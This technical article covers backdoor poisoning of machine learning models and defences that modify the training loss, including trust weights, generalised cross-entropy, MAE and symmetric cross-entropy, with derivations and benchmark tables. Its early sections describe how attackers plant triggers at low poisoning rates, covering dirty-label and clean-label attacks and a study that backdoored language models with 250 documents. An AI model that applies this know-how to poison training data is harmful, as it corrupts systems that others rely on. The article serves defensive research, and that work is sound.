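# Trust-weighted and noise-robust loss functions as defences against training-data poisoning

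## Backdoor poisoning and defences that change the training loss

In backdoor poisoning, an attacker adds or alters a small share of a machine learning model's training samples so that the trained model gives an output the attacker chose, the target label, whenever a particular pattern appears in the input. This pattern, called the trigger, may be a few pixels, a word, a phrase or a style of writing. The model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. Trust-weighted and noise-robust loss functions are defences that leave the poisoned data in place and change the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so that poisoned samples influence the model less. Some use a loss designed for datasets with wrong labels, and generalised cross-entropy is one example. Others multiply each sample's loss by an estimate of how trustworthy the sample is.

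The backdoor idea goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a US street sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when they had a special sticker, but lost less than 1% in accuracy on ordinary signs. Language models have the same weakness. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch, and found that 250 poisoned documents made every model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

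### How an attacker poisons a dataset

Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 labelled photographs, 1,000 in each of ten classes. An attacker picks 500 photographs from classes other than "truck", pastes a small white square into the corner of each and changes its label to "truck". The square is the trigger, "truck" is the target label, and the poisoning rate, the share of training samples that are poisoned, is 5%. Now 1,500 photographs are labelled "truck", and a third of them show something else. Every photograph with the square has that label, so the square alone predicts it perfectly. If the attacker also adds cover samples, which have the trigger but keep their correct labels, the prediction is no longer perfect.

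*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) describes these steps as the standard attack. The attack usually needs less than 5%. When Turner and colleagues reproduced it on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, about 75 poisoned images were enough. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tried six attacks on the same images, and four succeeded almost every time at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

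This is a dirty-label attack because it changes labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker would paste the square onto 500 of the 1,000 real trucks and leave their labels alone, so a person checking the data would find nothing mislabelled. This simple version mostly fails. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on a quarter of the target class's images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten possible target classes. A model can recognise a truck by its wheels and cab, so training does little to make it rely on the square. Turner and colleagues then distorted the images slightly before adding the trigger, which made them hard to classify by model but left the object recognisable to a person. With 75 such images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes. A later clean-label attack, *Narcissus* (2022), needed to poison only 0.05%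 of the training set.

The distinction matters for defences that come from research on wrong labels, because a clean-label attack contains no wrong labels to find. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes dirty-label poison as often the easiest kind to detect. Another survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), lists generalised cross-entropy and sample reweighting among the defences that act during training, and judges most such defences largely ineffective against clean-label attacks. Good results against dirty-label poison are therefore weak evidence that a defence works against clean-label poison. Most of the available results are for dirty-label poison. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the tests rarely included clean-label attacks.

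### What each side controls

The attacker in this setting can only write some of the training data. In *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) specify that the attacker has no access to the model's architecture, the training procedure or the system that runs the finished model. Gu and colleagues had studied a stronger attacker, a contractor who trains the model on the user's behalf. A better loss does not help against that attacker, because the contractor chooses the loss. An attacker who can only write data may still know the architecture and the training method. Turner and colleagues assume so, because most people use the same standard ones.

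The defender controls all of training and can clean the data, reweight it or pick another loss, but does not know the trigger, the target label or the poisoning rate. The rate may be zero, in which case a defence that always discards or suppresses a fixed share of the data does this only to clean samples. Some methods also assume a small set of samples verified as clean, which is a substantial extra requirement.

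Li and colleagues write the training loss on a poisoned dataset as the sum of a clean task and a backdoor task. In the photograph example, the clean task has 9,500 terms and the backdoor task has 500. Ordinary training minimises both tasks, but the defender wants to minimise only the clean one. If the defender knew which 500 terms belonged to the backdoor task, deleting them would be enough.

### Cross-entropy and its pull on a sample

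To see how a loss can treat the two groups differently, it helps to look at what the standard one does. A classifier computes a score s for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials:

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The label probability p is the probability the model gives to the label in the training data, whether or not that label is right. For an image of a dog with a white square, labelled "truck", p is the probability of "truck". Cross-entropy is the loss −log p, which is zero when p = 1, about 2.3 when p = 0.1 and about 4.6 when p = 0.01.

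Training lowers the loss in gradient steps. Each step computes how the average loss L over a batch of samples changes with each of the model's parameters θ, then moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that reduces L. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L, where η is the step size.

How hard does one sample pull in such a step? The loss changes with the label probability at the rate −1/p. The label probability changes with the score of the labelled class at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

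∂L/∂s = −(1/p) · p(1 − p) = −(1 − p)

so a step pushes the score of the labelled class up with strength 1 − p. It pushes the other scores down with strengths that also add up to 1 − p. Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, use this to split the gradient into a direction, which is the same for many different losses, and a weight, which is where those losses differ. For cross-entropy the weight is 1 − p. The final change in the parameters also depends on the input and the network, but the factor 1 − p scales all of it.

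At the start of training, p is about 0.1 for every photograph, so each one pulls with strength 0.9 and the 500 poisoned photographs supply 5% of the total, the same as their share of the data. Suppose the model later fits the 9,500 clean photographs to p = 0.99 but still gives the poisoned ones p = 0.1. The clean photographs together then pull with strength 9,500 × 0.01 = 95, and the poisoned ones with 500 × 0.9 = 450, so 5% of the data accounts for more than four-fifths of the pull. Models often learn real backdoors earlier than this, so the second case describes ordinary labelling errors better than it describes the attack. But it shows that cross-entropy concentrates on whatever the model has not yet fitted, which is useful when that is a difficult clean photograph.

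The same property explains why the clean-label attack uses distorted images. An easily recognised truck soon reaches a high p and stops influencing training, so the model has no need to learn the square. If the truck is hard to recognise, it keeps influencing training until the model finds a feature that predicts the correct label, and the square is the easiest one to learn.

Yang and colleagues blame the unboundedness of cross-entropy. The loss and its slope, 1/p, grow without limit as p, the probability the model assigns to the given label, approaches zero. But the gradient with respect to the scores never exceeds 1, because the factor p(1 − p) cancels the 1/p. A single mislabelled sample therefore cannot overwhelm a batch through this gradient. The problem is that the sample's gradient stays close to full strength until the model fits the wrong label.

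### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe the result of a defence. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label. Turner and colleagues count only inputs that do not belong to the target class to begin with:

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = target label | y ≠ target label ]

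Here f is the model, T adds the trigger to the input x, and y is the true class. With a test set of 1,000 photographs, 100 in each class, a tester would paste the square onto the 900 that are not trucks. If the model labels 855 of them "truck", the ASR is 95%. Real trucks are excluded because a flawless model with no backdoor would still label all 100 of them "truck", and counting them would give it an ASR of 10%. The same measures can be used for generated text. For a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, Souly and colleagues define the ASR as the share of triggered outputs that switch, and clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs that do not.

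Clean accuracy and ASR need to be read together. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor because a held-out test set contains no triggers, so Gu and colleagues' street-sign model would have passed a test of clean accuracy alone. A low ASR may come from a model that no longer classifies usefully. For example, a model that answers "dog" to every input has an ASR of zero and a clean accuracy of 10%.

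Published defences fail in both ways. Abad and colleagues tested a range of them on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, AIBD reduced the average ASR to 0.0%, but average clean accuracy was only 3.5%. At a rate of 20%, BadExpert kept clean accuracy at 80.1% but left the ASR at 98.7%. Despite results like these, many papers don't report both measures. In the literature Abad and colleagues surveyed, about 65% of papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences gave the ASR, but only 48% and 39% gave clean accuracy. A reported fall in clean accuracy can also be hard to interpret. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) point out in *TARE* that a fall measured only on a poisoned model combines the effect of removing the backdoor with the effect the defence has on any model.

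### Filtering, training and repair

A defender can act before, during or after training. Before training, the usual step is to filter out suspicious samples. Turner and colleagues tried a basic version of this. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, used it to score a training set in which 100 of 50,000 images were poisoned, and looked at the images with the highest loss. The top 300 contained about 20 poisoned images, far more than chance would give, but deleting all 300 would have removed some 280 clean images and left about 80 poisoned ones, roughly as many as the standard attack needs. After training, the defender can try to repair the model, for instance by pruning parts of it or training it further on clean data. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed work at this stage, and 33%, the group that includes loss-based defences, work during training. A loss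 function can reduce the weight of a doubtful sample where a filter would discard it, and can adjust that weight as training goes on. It is meant to stop the model from learning the backdoor, whereas repair tries to remove the backdoor afterwards.

### Two meanings of "trust"

Papers on these defences use "trust" in two senses. One is trust in a whole sample. In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) multiply each sample's cross-entropy by a number between 0 and 1 that is small when the sample looks poisoned. This multiplier, w, is a trust weight, and it changes the sample's pull from 1 − p to w(1 − p). With w = 0.2, the dog labelled "truck" at p = 0.1 pulls with strength 0.18 instead of 0.9. With w = 0, it is effectively removed from the dataset.

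The other is trust in the written label as against the model's own prediction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Named Entity Recognition via Noise Aware Training Mechanism with Data Filter*, object that cross-entropy trusts labels absolutely, even wrong ones, and propose a loss with a setting that shifts some of that trust to the model's output. Yang and colleagues make the shift gradual, relying on the labels early in training and increasingly on the model's predictions later. Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026), in *LiNC*, whose subject is mislabelled medical images and not backdoors, give every sample its own trust value α and train the model towards a blend:

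target = (1 − α) · model's prediction + α · written label

At α = 1 this is ordinary cross-entropy, and at α = 0 the model learns only from itself.

If training treats the prediction inside the blend as fixed, blending the label with the model's prediction gives a pull of α(1 − p), exactly the same as a trust weight of α. Replacing the label has a different effect. Moturu and colleagues do this in their last phase, giving the least trusted samples the class to which the model assigns the highest probability. Suppose the model still classifies the dog with the white square as a dog. A trust weight of zero would remove the photograph's influence on training, while relabelling it "dog" would make it evidence that the square does not mean "truck".

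That only works if the model has not yet learned the backdoor. Once it has, it predicts "truck" for the dog, so replacing the label with the prediction changes nothing. Trust in the false label can also grow. In *LiNC*, the trust value α rises whenever −log p is smaller than the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how undecided the model is. If the model gives "truck" a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes, −log p is 0.11 and the entropy is 0.54, so α rises. In a clean-label attack, the label is correct, so changing the trust in it does not help, and only lowering the weight of the whole sample can reduce its influence.

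## Noise-robust losses and the weights hidden in them

Cross-entropy keeps pushing the model towards a wrong label until the model fits it. This is a problem even without an attacker, because large datasets contain many honest labelling mistakes. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (Novello and Tonello, 2025) cites estimates that range from 8% to 38.5% of a dataset's labels. Noise-robust losses come from research on these mistakes. They change how the loss depends on the label probability p so that wrong labels do less damage, without trying to identify which labels are wrong.

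### How labels go wrong

The simplest model of labelling errors is symmetric noise. Every label has the same probability η, called the noise rate, of being wrong, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other k − 1 classes. With ten classes and η = 0.4, a photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog" with probability 0.6 and gets each of the nine wrong labels, such as "truck", with probability 0.4/9, or about 0.044.

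Real labelling errors are less uniform, since people confuse cats with dogs more often than with ships. In class-dependent noise, also called asymmetric noise, the probability of each wrong label depends on the true class. The usual test on CIFAR-10 relabels a share of the trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses, and swaps some cats and dogs. Within a class, every image is equally likely to be mislabelled. In instance-dependent noise, the probability also depends on the image, so a blurred photo of a cat may be mislabelled more often than a sharp one.

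### The tolerance theorem

Write L(f(x), i) for the loss of a model f on input x when the written label is i. The clean risk R(f) is the average loss with correct labels, and the noisy risk R^η(f) is the average loss with noisy ones. Training can only measure the noisy risk. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, asked when the model that minimises the noisy risk also minimises the clean risk. Their condition is that the losses for all k possible labels add up to a constant C, whatever the input and the model:

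L(f(x), 1) + L(f(x), 2) + … + L(f(x), k) = C

With a symmetric loss, changing a prediction to lower the loss for one label raises the total loss for the other labels by the same amount.

To prove the theorem, take a sample whose correct label is y. Under symmetric noise it keeps that label with probability 1 − η and gets each wrong label with probability η/(k − 1), so its expected loss is

(1 − η) · L(f(x), y) + η/(k − 1) · Σ_{i≠y} L(f(x), i)

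All k losses add up to C, so the losses for the wrong labels add up to C − L(f(x), y). Putting this into the second term gives

(1 − η) · L(f(x), y) + η/(k − 1) · (C − L(f(x), y))

The loss for the correct label now appears twice, with a total coefficient of 1 − η − η/(k − 1), which equals 1 − ηk/(k − 1). Averaging over all samples gives

R^η(f) = (1 − ηk/(k − 1)) · R(f) + ηC/(k − 1)

The last term is the same for every model. The first term is the clean risk times a factor that is positive when η is below (k − 1)/k. Under that condition, the noisy risk ranks all models in the same order as the clean risk, so the same model minimises both.

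With ten classes and 40% noise, the multiplier is 0.56. It reaches zero at 90% noise, when the correct label is as common as each wrong one, so the labels contain no information.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof relies on symmetric noise, meaning that errors spread evenly over the wrong classes and do not depend on the input. Backdoor poisoning violates both conditions.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove versions for less regular noise, but under stronger assumptions. For class-dependent noise, each wrong label must be rarer than the correct one, so the guarantee can hold if 40% of cats are labelled "dog" but not if 60% are. Each individual loss must also lie between 0 and C/(k − 1), and the best model must have a clean risk of exactly zero, a condition they call restrictive. If the noise rate varies between inputs but errors still spread evenly over the wrong classes, the guarantee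 again requires zero clean risk. If the best model's clean risk is above zero, they prove only an upper bound on the clean risk of the model that minimises the noisy risk. In a ten-class problem where the noise rate reaches 60% for some inputs, this bound is three times the lowest possible clean risk.

The theorem also describes the minimum of the average loss over the whole population of possible samples, not what gradient steps reach on a finite dataset. This affects how to interpret its result for cross-entropy, which is not symmetric. With ten classes, the cross-entropy losses for the ten possible labels add up to 23.0 if the model gives every class a probability of 0.1, and to 41.5 if it gives one class 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. Symmetry of the loss is sufficient for noise tolerance but not necessary, and Novello and Tonello prove that cross-entropy does tolerate symmetric noise,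 although many papers concluded that it does not.

The reason is fairly simple. A model that can fit any probabilities minimises cross-entropy by reproducing the frequencies of the noisy labels. Under symmetric noise the frequency of class i is

(1 − ηk/(k − 1)) · (true probability of i) + η/(k − 1)

With 40% label noise, a model that minimises cross-entropy gives a clear photograph of a dog a probability of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.044 for each of the other nine classes. The model is less confident than it should be, but it still predicts "dog". Ghosh and colleagues define noise tolerance by the accuracy of the predicted classes, so cross-entropy meets their definition.

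In experiments, however, cross-entropy does much worse than symmetric losses, so the difference must arise in training. A large network is trained on one written label per photograph and can memorise it, in which case its prediction never settles at 0.6. Ou and Zhang made robust losses vulnerable to label noise, and made cross-entropy look robust, by changing only the schedule of step sizes. This is further evidence that the theorem alone does not explain which losses are robust in practice.

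### Mean absolute error and its relatives

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the standard example of a symmetric loss. It adds up the distances between the model's probabilities and the label, with the label written as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. The labelled class contributes 1 − p, and the other classes together contribute another 1 − p, so the total is 2(1 − p). The factor 2 only rescales the steps, and most papers drop it:

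MAE = 1 − p

The values of 1 − p for all k labels add up to k − 1, because the probabilities add up to 1. Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, point out that 1 − p is also the chance that the model's answer differs from the label if the model picks its answer at random according to its own probabilities.

MAE trains slowly and can fit clean data badly, which is the subject of the next section. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, therefore proposed a loss between MAE and cross-entropy, with a setting q between 0 and 1:

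GCE = (1 − p^q)/q

Generalised cross-entropy (GCE) equals MAE at q = 1 and approaches cross-entropy, −log p, as q approaches 0. For values in between, it is only approximately symmetric. With ten classes and Zhang and Sabuncu's usual choice of q = 0.7, the loss summed over all labels always lies between 11.4 and 12.9, so the theorem holds approximately. Under 40% symmetric noise, their bound implies that the model with the lowest noisy risk has a clean risk at most 0.11 above the minimum, where the largest possible loss is 1.43.

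Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, took another route. Cross-entropy is −Σ t_i log p_i, where t_i is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Reverse cross-entropy (RCE) exchanges the two:

RCE = −Σ p_i log t_i

Their motivation is that when labels are unreliable, the model's prediction may reflect the truth better than the label does. The formula contains log 0, which is undefined, so Wang and colleagues replace it with a negative constant A. The labelled class then contributes nothing, because log 1 = 0, and each other class contributes −A · p_i. Those probabilities add up to 1 − p, so

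RCE = −A(1 − p)

This is MAE multiplied by a constant, and at A = −2 it equals the version of MAE with the factor 2. So RCE has a different justification from MAE but trains a model in the same way, apart from the step size.

Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) is a weighted sum of cross-entropy and reverse cross-entropy, α · CE + β · RCE. It is called symmetric because the label and the prediction swap roles between the two terms. SCE doesn't meet the theorem's symmetry condition, because its cross-entropy term doesn't have a constant sum over the classes.

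### Deriving the implicit weights

All these losses depend on the model's output only through p, so the weight for each is the slope of the loss with respect to p multiplied by p(1 − p), the slope of p with respect to the score. The same calculation gives the weight of 1 − p for cross-entropy.

For MAE the first slope is −1, which leaves a weight of p(1 − p). For GCE it is −p^(q−1), so the weight is

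p^(q−1) · p(1 − p) = p^q(1 − p)

SCE has the weight α(1 − p) + β|A| · p(1 − p), the sum of its two parts.

Once the softmax is included, MAE gives most weight to samples with p near 0.5 and little to those with p near 0 or 1. Ou and Zhang make this point to correct Zhang and Sabuncu, who considered only the slope of the loss with respect to p and concluded that MAE treats every sample equally. For GCE with q = 0.7, the weight peaks at p = 0.41.

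The table gives the weights at four values of p. The SCE weights use the settings Wang and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10 (α = 0.1, β = 1, A = −4) and are divided by 4.1 to put them on the same scale as the others.

| Label probability p | CE: 1 − p | GCE, q = 0.7: p^q(1 − p) | MAE and RCE: p(1 − p) | SCE, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.117 | 0.048 | 0.070 |
| 0.2 | 0.800 | 0.259 | 0.160 | 0.176 |
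| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.308 | 0.250 | 0.256 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.093 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The gradients of cross-entropy, GCE and MAE hardly differ at p = 0.9. At p = 0.05, the cross-entropy gradient is about eight times as large as GCE's and twenty times as large as MAE's.

GCE therefore acts like cross-entropy with a trust weight of p^q, and MAE like cross-entropy with a weight of p. Training recalculates the weight at every step from the model's current prediction, so the more the model agrees with a label, the more that label counts. This needs no second model or clean data, but it helps only if the model's disagreement with a label is a sign that the label is wrong.

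### Why a wrong label has little influence

When label errors are random, disagreement between the model's prediction and the label is usually a sign that the label is wrong. Suppose a photograph of a dog is labelled "ship" by accident. It looks like hundreds of other dog photographs, most of them labelled "dog", and every training step that fits those photographs also lowers the predicted probability of "ship" for this one. The dogs labelled "ship" have nothing in common that sets them apart from other dogs, so the model can fit their labels only by memorising each photograph, which usually takes longer than learning what a dog looks like.

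Ou and Zhang found that ordinary gradient training already slows the learning of wrongly labelled samples, and sometimes makes the model unlearn them. MAE and GCE widen the gap between these samples and correctly labelled ones, because they weight each sample according to p, the probability the model assigns to its given label. When p falls for a wrongly labelled sample, its weight falls too, so it loses the influence it would need for p to rise again. The weight of a correctly labelled sample grows with p until p reaches the middle of its range.

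Suppose 500 of 10,000 photographs have random wrong labels, and the model gives the correct labels p = 0.9 and the wrong ones p = 0.05. The wrong labels make up 5% of the data, but they supply 33% of the total gradient magnitude under cross-entropy, 6% under GCE and 3% under MAE.

The advantage shrinks as training continues, because the correct labels lose their pull too. Suppose that 40% of the labels are wrong, and the model has fitted the correct ones to p = 0.99 while the wrong ones are still at 0.05. Each correct sample then pulls with a strength of only about 0.01, so the wrong labels supply 89% of the total pull under GCE and 76% under MAE. These shares ignore the direction of the pulls, and the correct samples regain their pull if a training step worsens their fit. But the pull of a wrong label is never exactly zero, and under GCE it rises as the model starts to memorise the label,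 until p passes 0.41. A wrong label would pull less than a correct one at p = 0.99 only if its own p fell to about 0.001.

Zhang and Sabuncu also propose truncated GCE, which is constant for p below a threshold they set at 0.5, so samples below it no longer affect training. A new model would put almost every sample below the threshold, so on CIFAR-10 they trained on everything for the first 40 of 120 passes through the data before discarding any samples. They repeated the selection every ten passes, which let a discarded sample return.

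### Accuracy under ordinary label noise

Ghosh and colleagues trained networks on two image datasets and four text datasets, and found MAE much more robust to label noise than cross-entropy. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, both losses gave over 99% accuracy with correct labels. With 60% symmetric noise, accuracy fell to 58.9% with cross-entropy but only to 98.0% with MAE. On CIFAR-10, both losses gave 78% accuracy with correct labels, and the same noise reduced it to 30.8% with cross-entropy and 53.3% with MAE.

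Their results also suggest that a bounded loss is not enough. Mean squared error is bounded but not symmetric. It did almost as well as MAE on MNIST, but on Reuters news stories with 60% noise it reached only 40.8% accuracy, compared with 46.7% for cross-entropy and 63.6% for MAE.

GCE outperformed both cross-entropy and MAE in Zhang and Sabuncu's main tests with symmetric noise. At a noise rate of 40% on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 87.1%, against 81.9% for cross-entropy and 67.0% for MAE in a larger network than the one Ghosh and colleagues used. With class-dependent noise that made 40% of the labels in the affected classes wrong, GCE reached 76.7%, below the 80.1% of cross-entropy. Zhang and Sabuncu suspect that the network became confident in some wrong labels because the confused classes look alike. The hidden weight would then favour those labels. Truncation raised GCE's accuracy to 82.3%.

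Wang and colleagues noticed that cross-entropy under noise learns some classes much less well than others. At 40% symmetric noise, a model trained with cross-entropy gave correctly labelled images in one hard class an average probability of about 0.5 for their label. Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) raised this to 0.95. Reverse cross-entropy (RCE) alone did not overfit but learned slowly, so they kept some cross-entropy in SCE. On CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, accuracy was 80.1% with SCE, 75.2% with generalized cross-entropy (GCE) and 66.6% with cross-entropy.

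The gains were much smaller on real labelling errors. Clothing1M contains a million shopping photographs whose labels were taken from the surrounding text, and about 62% of the labels are correct. Wang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 68.8% for cross-entropy, 69.8% for GCE and 71.0% for SCE.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Hu and Ma's *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (July 2026) compares these losses with newer ones and finds that GCE still overfits wrong labels late in training. On CIFAR-100, with artificial and human labelling errors, its test accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off or fell under several kinds of noise. The same happened with NCE+AUL, a more recent combination of two robust losses. Hu and Ma explain that correctly labelled samples dominate early training and keep the mislabelled ones close to their true classes, but that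 the network later learns to separate the mislabelled samples from them.

Zhang and Sabuncu saw signs of this in 2018. Their main results come from the point in training where validation accuracy was highest, which hides any later decline. In a separate test, they measured accuracy after 100 passes through the data, using a small network and 40% symmetric noise. GCE reached 64.8%, hardly better than cross-entropy at 62.4%, while MAE reached 74.3% and truncated GCE 79.1%. They attributed GCE's poor result to overfitting that had started long before. A larger q can delay or prevent this overfitting, but the value needed rises with the noise rate, and too large a q lowers accuracy.

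The table shows test accuracy, in percent, from part of Hu and Ma's comparison. BEF, one of two losses they propose, combines a term that separates the labelled class from the rest with a term that compares the labelled class with each of the others in turn. CIFAR-10N uses the CIFAR-10 images with labels assigned by people, and "worst" is its noisiest version. WebVision consists of images collected from the web.

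| Dataset and noise | CE | GCE | SCE | BEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, correct labels | 90.4 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 58.1 | 82.3 | 79.4 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 19.2 | 26.3 | 27.6 | 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% class-dependent | 73.6 | 72.8 | 74.0 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 61.8 | 75.3 | 73.7 | 82.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 40.0 | 57.5 | 38.8 | 64.6 |
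| WebVision | 65.5 | 69.9 | – | 72.2 |
| Clothing1M | 68.0 | 69.1 | – | 70.0 |

GCE remains far better than cross-entropy at moderate symmetric noise, and it also helps with human labelling errors. It gives no benefit under 40% class-dependent noise, a weakness Zhang and Sabuncu also reported. Newer losses beat it throughout, though by less than a point on Clothing1M.

SCE's poor result on CIFAR-100 may be due to its settings. For that dataset, Wang and colleagues chose α = 6 and β = 0.1, which gives a weight of (1 − p)(6 + 0.4p). The robust part adds at most 7% to this weight, so the loss is essentially cross-entropy with larger steps.

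These settings are generally hard to choose because the right choice depends on the noise rate, which the user rarely knows. Kurucu, Kumbasar and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, warn that a bad choice can stop training from converging. Their loss has a single setting that moves it from a mixture of cross-entropy and MAE towards MAE alone, and training adjusts this setting along with the model's parameters. Bondugula and colleagues keep the GCE formula but replace the softmax with a conversion matched to the chosen setting. This makes the loss convex in the scores, which removes one source of difficulty in training, and they report faster convergence and better accuracy under noise.

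Other recent work combines a robust loss with other components. In *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) train two small text classifiers to sort the data and ask a large language model to relabel the samples that look wrong. They use cross-entropy for the samples they consider clean and RCE for the relabelled ones, because the language model also makes mistakes.

MAE is now also used to fine-tune language models, where each token of the training text acts as a label. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes the loss −p as recently popularised. This loss differs from MAE only by a constant, so its implicit weight is again p(1 − p), and tokens that the model finds very unlikely have little effect. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared −p and −p^10 with cross-entropy on models of different ability. The weight of −p^10 is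 10p^10(1 − p), which is 0.35 at p = 0.9 but only 0.005 at p = 0.5. Losses of this kind consistently did better where the model was strong at the task, and cross-entropy did better where it was weak, plausibly because a strong model's low probability is evidence of a bad token, while a weak model gives low probabilities to good tokens as well.

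## Why noise-robust losses can underfit clean data

Noise-robust losses produce small gradients on samples whose labels the model assigns a low probability. At the start of training, these include correctly labelled samples, because the model has not learned anything yet. A robust loss can therefore cause underfitting, where the model has poor accuracy even on the training samples. This can happen even when every label is correct and nobody has poisoned the data.

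### Where the label probability starts

An untrained classifier has random parameters, so on average it gives each of k classes a probability of 1/k. Ou and Zhang trace underfitting to this starting point. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the classifier to fit a sample at that point.

| Classes | Starting p | CE | GCE, q = 0.7 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
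| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.0079 | 0.0010 |

Larger training steps don't solve the problem. With 100 classes, the MAE weight starts at 4% of its peak, so steps large enough to start training would be about 25 times too large once samples reached the middle of the range. MAE still failed when Ou and Zhang rescaled every loss to have the same maximum weight.

Their analysis uses the log-odds of the label, log(p/(1 − p)). If the starting scores are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the average log-odds are approximately

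−log(k − 1) − 1/2 + (e − 1)/(2(k − 1))

This gives −2.6 for 10 classes and −5.1 for 100, which correspond to label probabilities of 0.07 and 0.006. A typical sample's label probability therefore starts somewhat below 1/k.

A low starting weight also takes a long time to grow. Suppose each training step raises a sample's log-odds by 0.1 times its weight. Under cross-entropy, the sample needs about 31 steps to get from p = 0.1 to p = 0.5, and 56 steps if it starts from 0.01. Under GCE it needs 84 and 389 steps, and under MAE 133 and 1,082. Real samples share parameters, so training on one can improve others. These step counts therefore don't predict training time, but they show why moving from 10 to 100 classes hurts MAE so much more than cross-entropy. Training usually shrinks the step size towards zero over a fixed number of passes through the data. In Ou and Zhang's runs with MAE on 100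 classes, the log-odds had barely improved by the time the steps became negligible. Averaged over the run, the updates were about 300 times smaller than with cross-entropy.

Bondugula and colleagues instead attribute the underfitting to GCE not being convex. The two explanations are compatible. When the losses are plotted against the log-odds, cross-entropy gets steeper as the prediction gets worse, while GCE and MAE flatten out. An untrained model with many classes starts on the flat part of those two curves.

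### The cost on clean labels

Ou and Zhang trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the original labels. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. Normalised cross-entropy (NCE) is cross-entropy divided by its sum over all possible labels.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, test | CIFAR-100, training | CIFAR-100, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 93.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 |
| SCE | 93.2 | 100.0 | 71.1 |
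| GCE, q = 0.3 | 92.8 | 99.9 | 70.1 |
| NCE + MAE | 92.4 | 92.3 | 68.3 |
| NCE | 91.2 | 31.6 | 29.7 |
| MAE | 91.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |

Cross-entropy, GCE and MAE are within about a point of each other on CIFAR-10, but MAE fails almost completely on CIFAR-100. The network is large enough for the task, since it fits the same training images perfectly with cross-entropy.

GCE's drop of less than a point on CIFAR-100 is a favourable case, because Ou and Zhang chose q = 0.3 for its good results on that dataset with clean labels. At p = 0.01, the weight is 0.25, about six times the weight at q = 0.7. They also quote an earlier result for GCE without this tuning, 63.1% against 71.3% for cross-entropy, and Hu and Ma found a similar gap in 2026, 64.6% against 71.4%. In *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2023) used q = 0.7 and found a gap of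 only two points, 73.9% against 75.9%. On this one dataset, GCE therefore lowers accuracy by about one to eight points, depending on q and the rest of the training setup.

However, a small q gives less protection. A wrong label at p = 0.05 pulls with strength 0.39 at q = 0.3, compared with 0.12 at q = 0.7. A user who tunes q only for clean accuracy will tend to choose a loss close to cross-entropy.

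MAE can underfit even with ten classes. Staats and colleagues measured 84.9% accuracy for MAE on clean CIFAR-10 and 91.3% for cross-entropy, though GCE did slightly better than both. Underfitting becomes severe with more classes. On the 1,000-class version of WebVision, GCE with q = 0.7 reached 13.3% and cross-entropy 62.6%. Ou and Zhang trained with MAE on WebVision subsets of 200 and 400 classes and got 0.5% and 0.25%, the same as random guessing. WebVision contains wrong labels, but cross-entropy reached 62.6% despite them.

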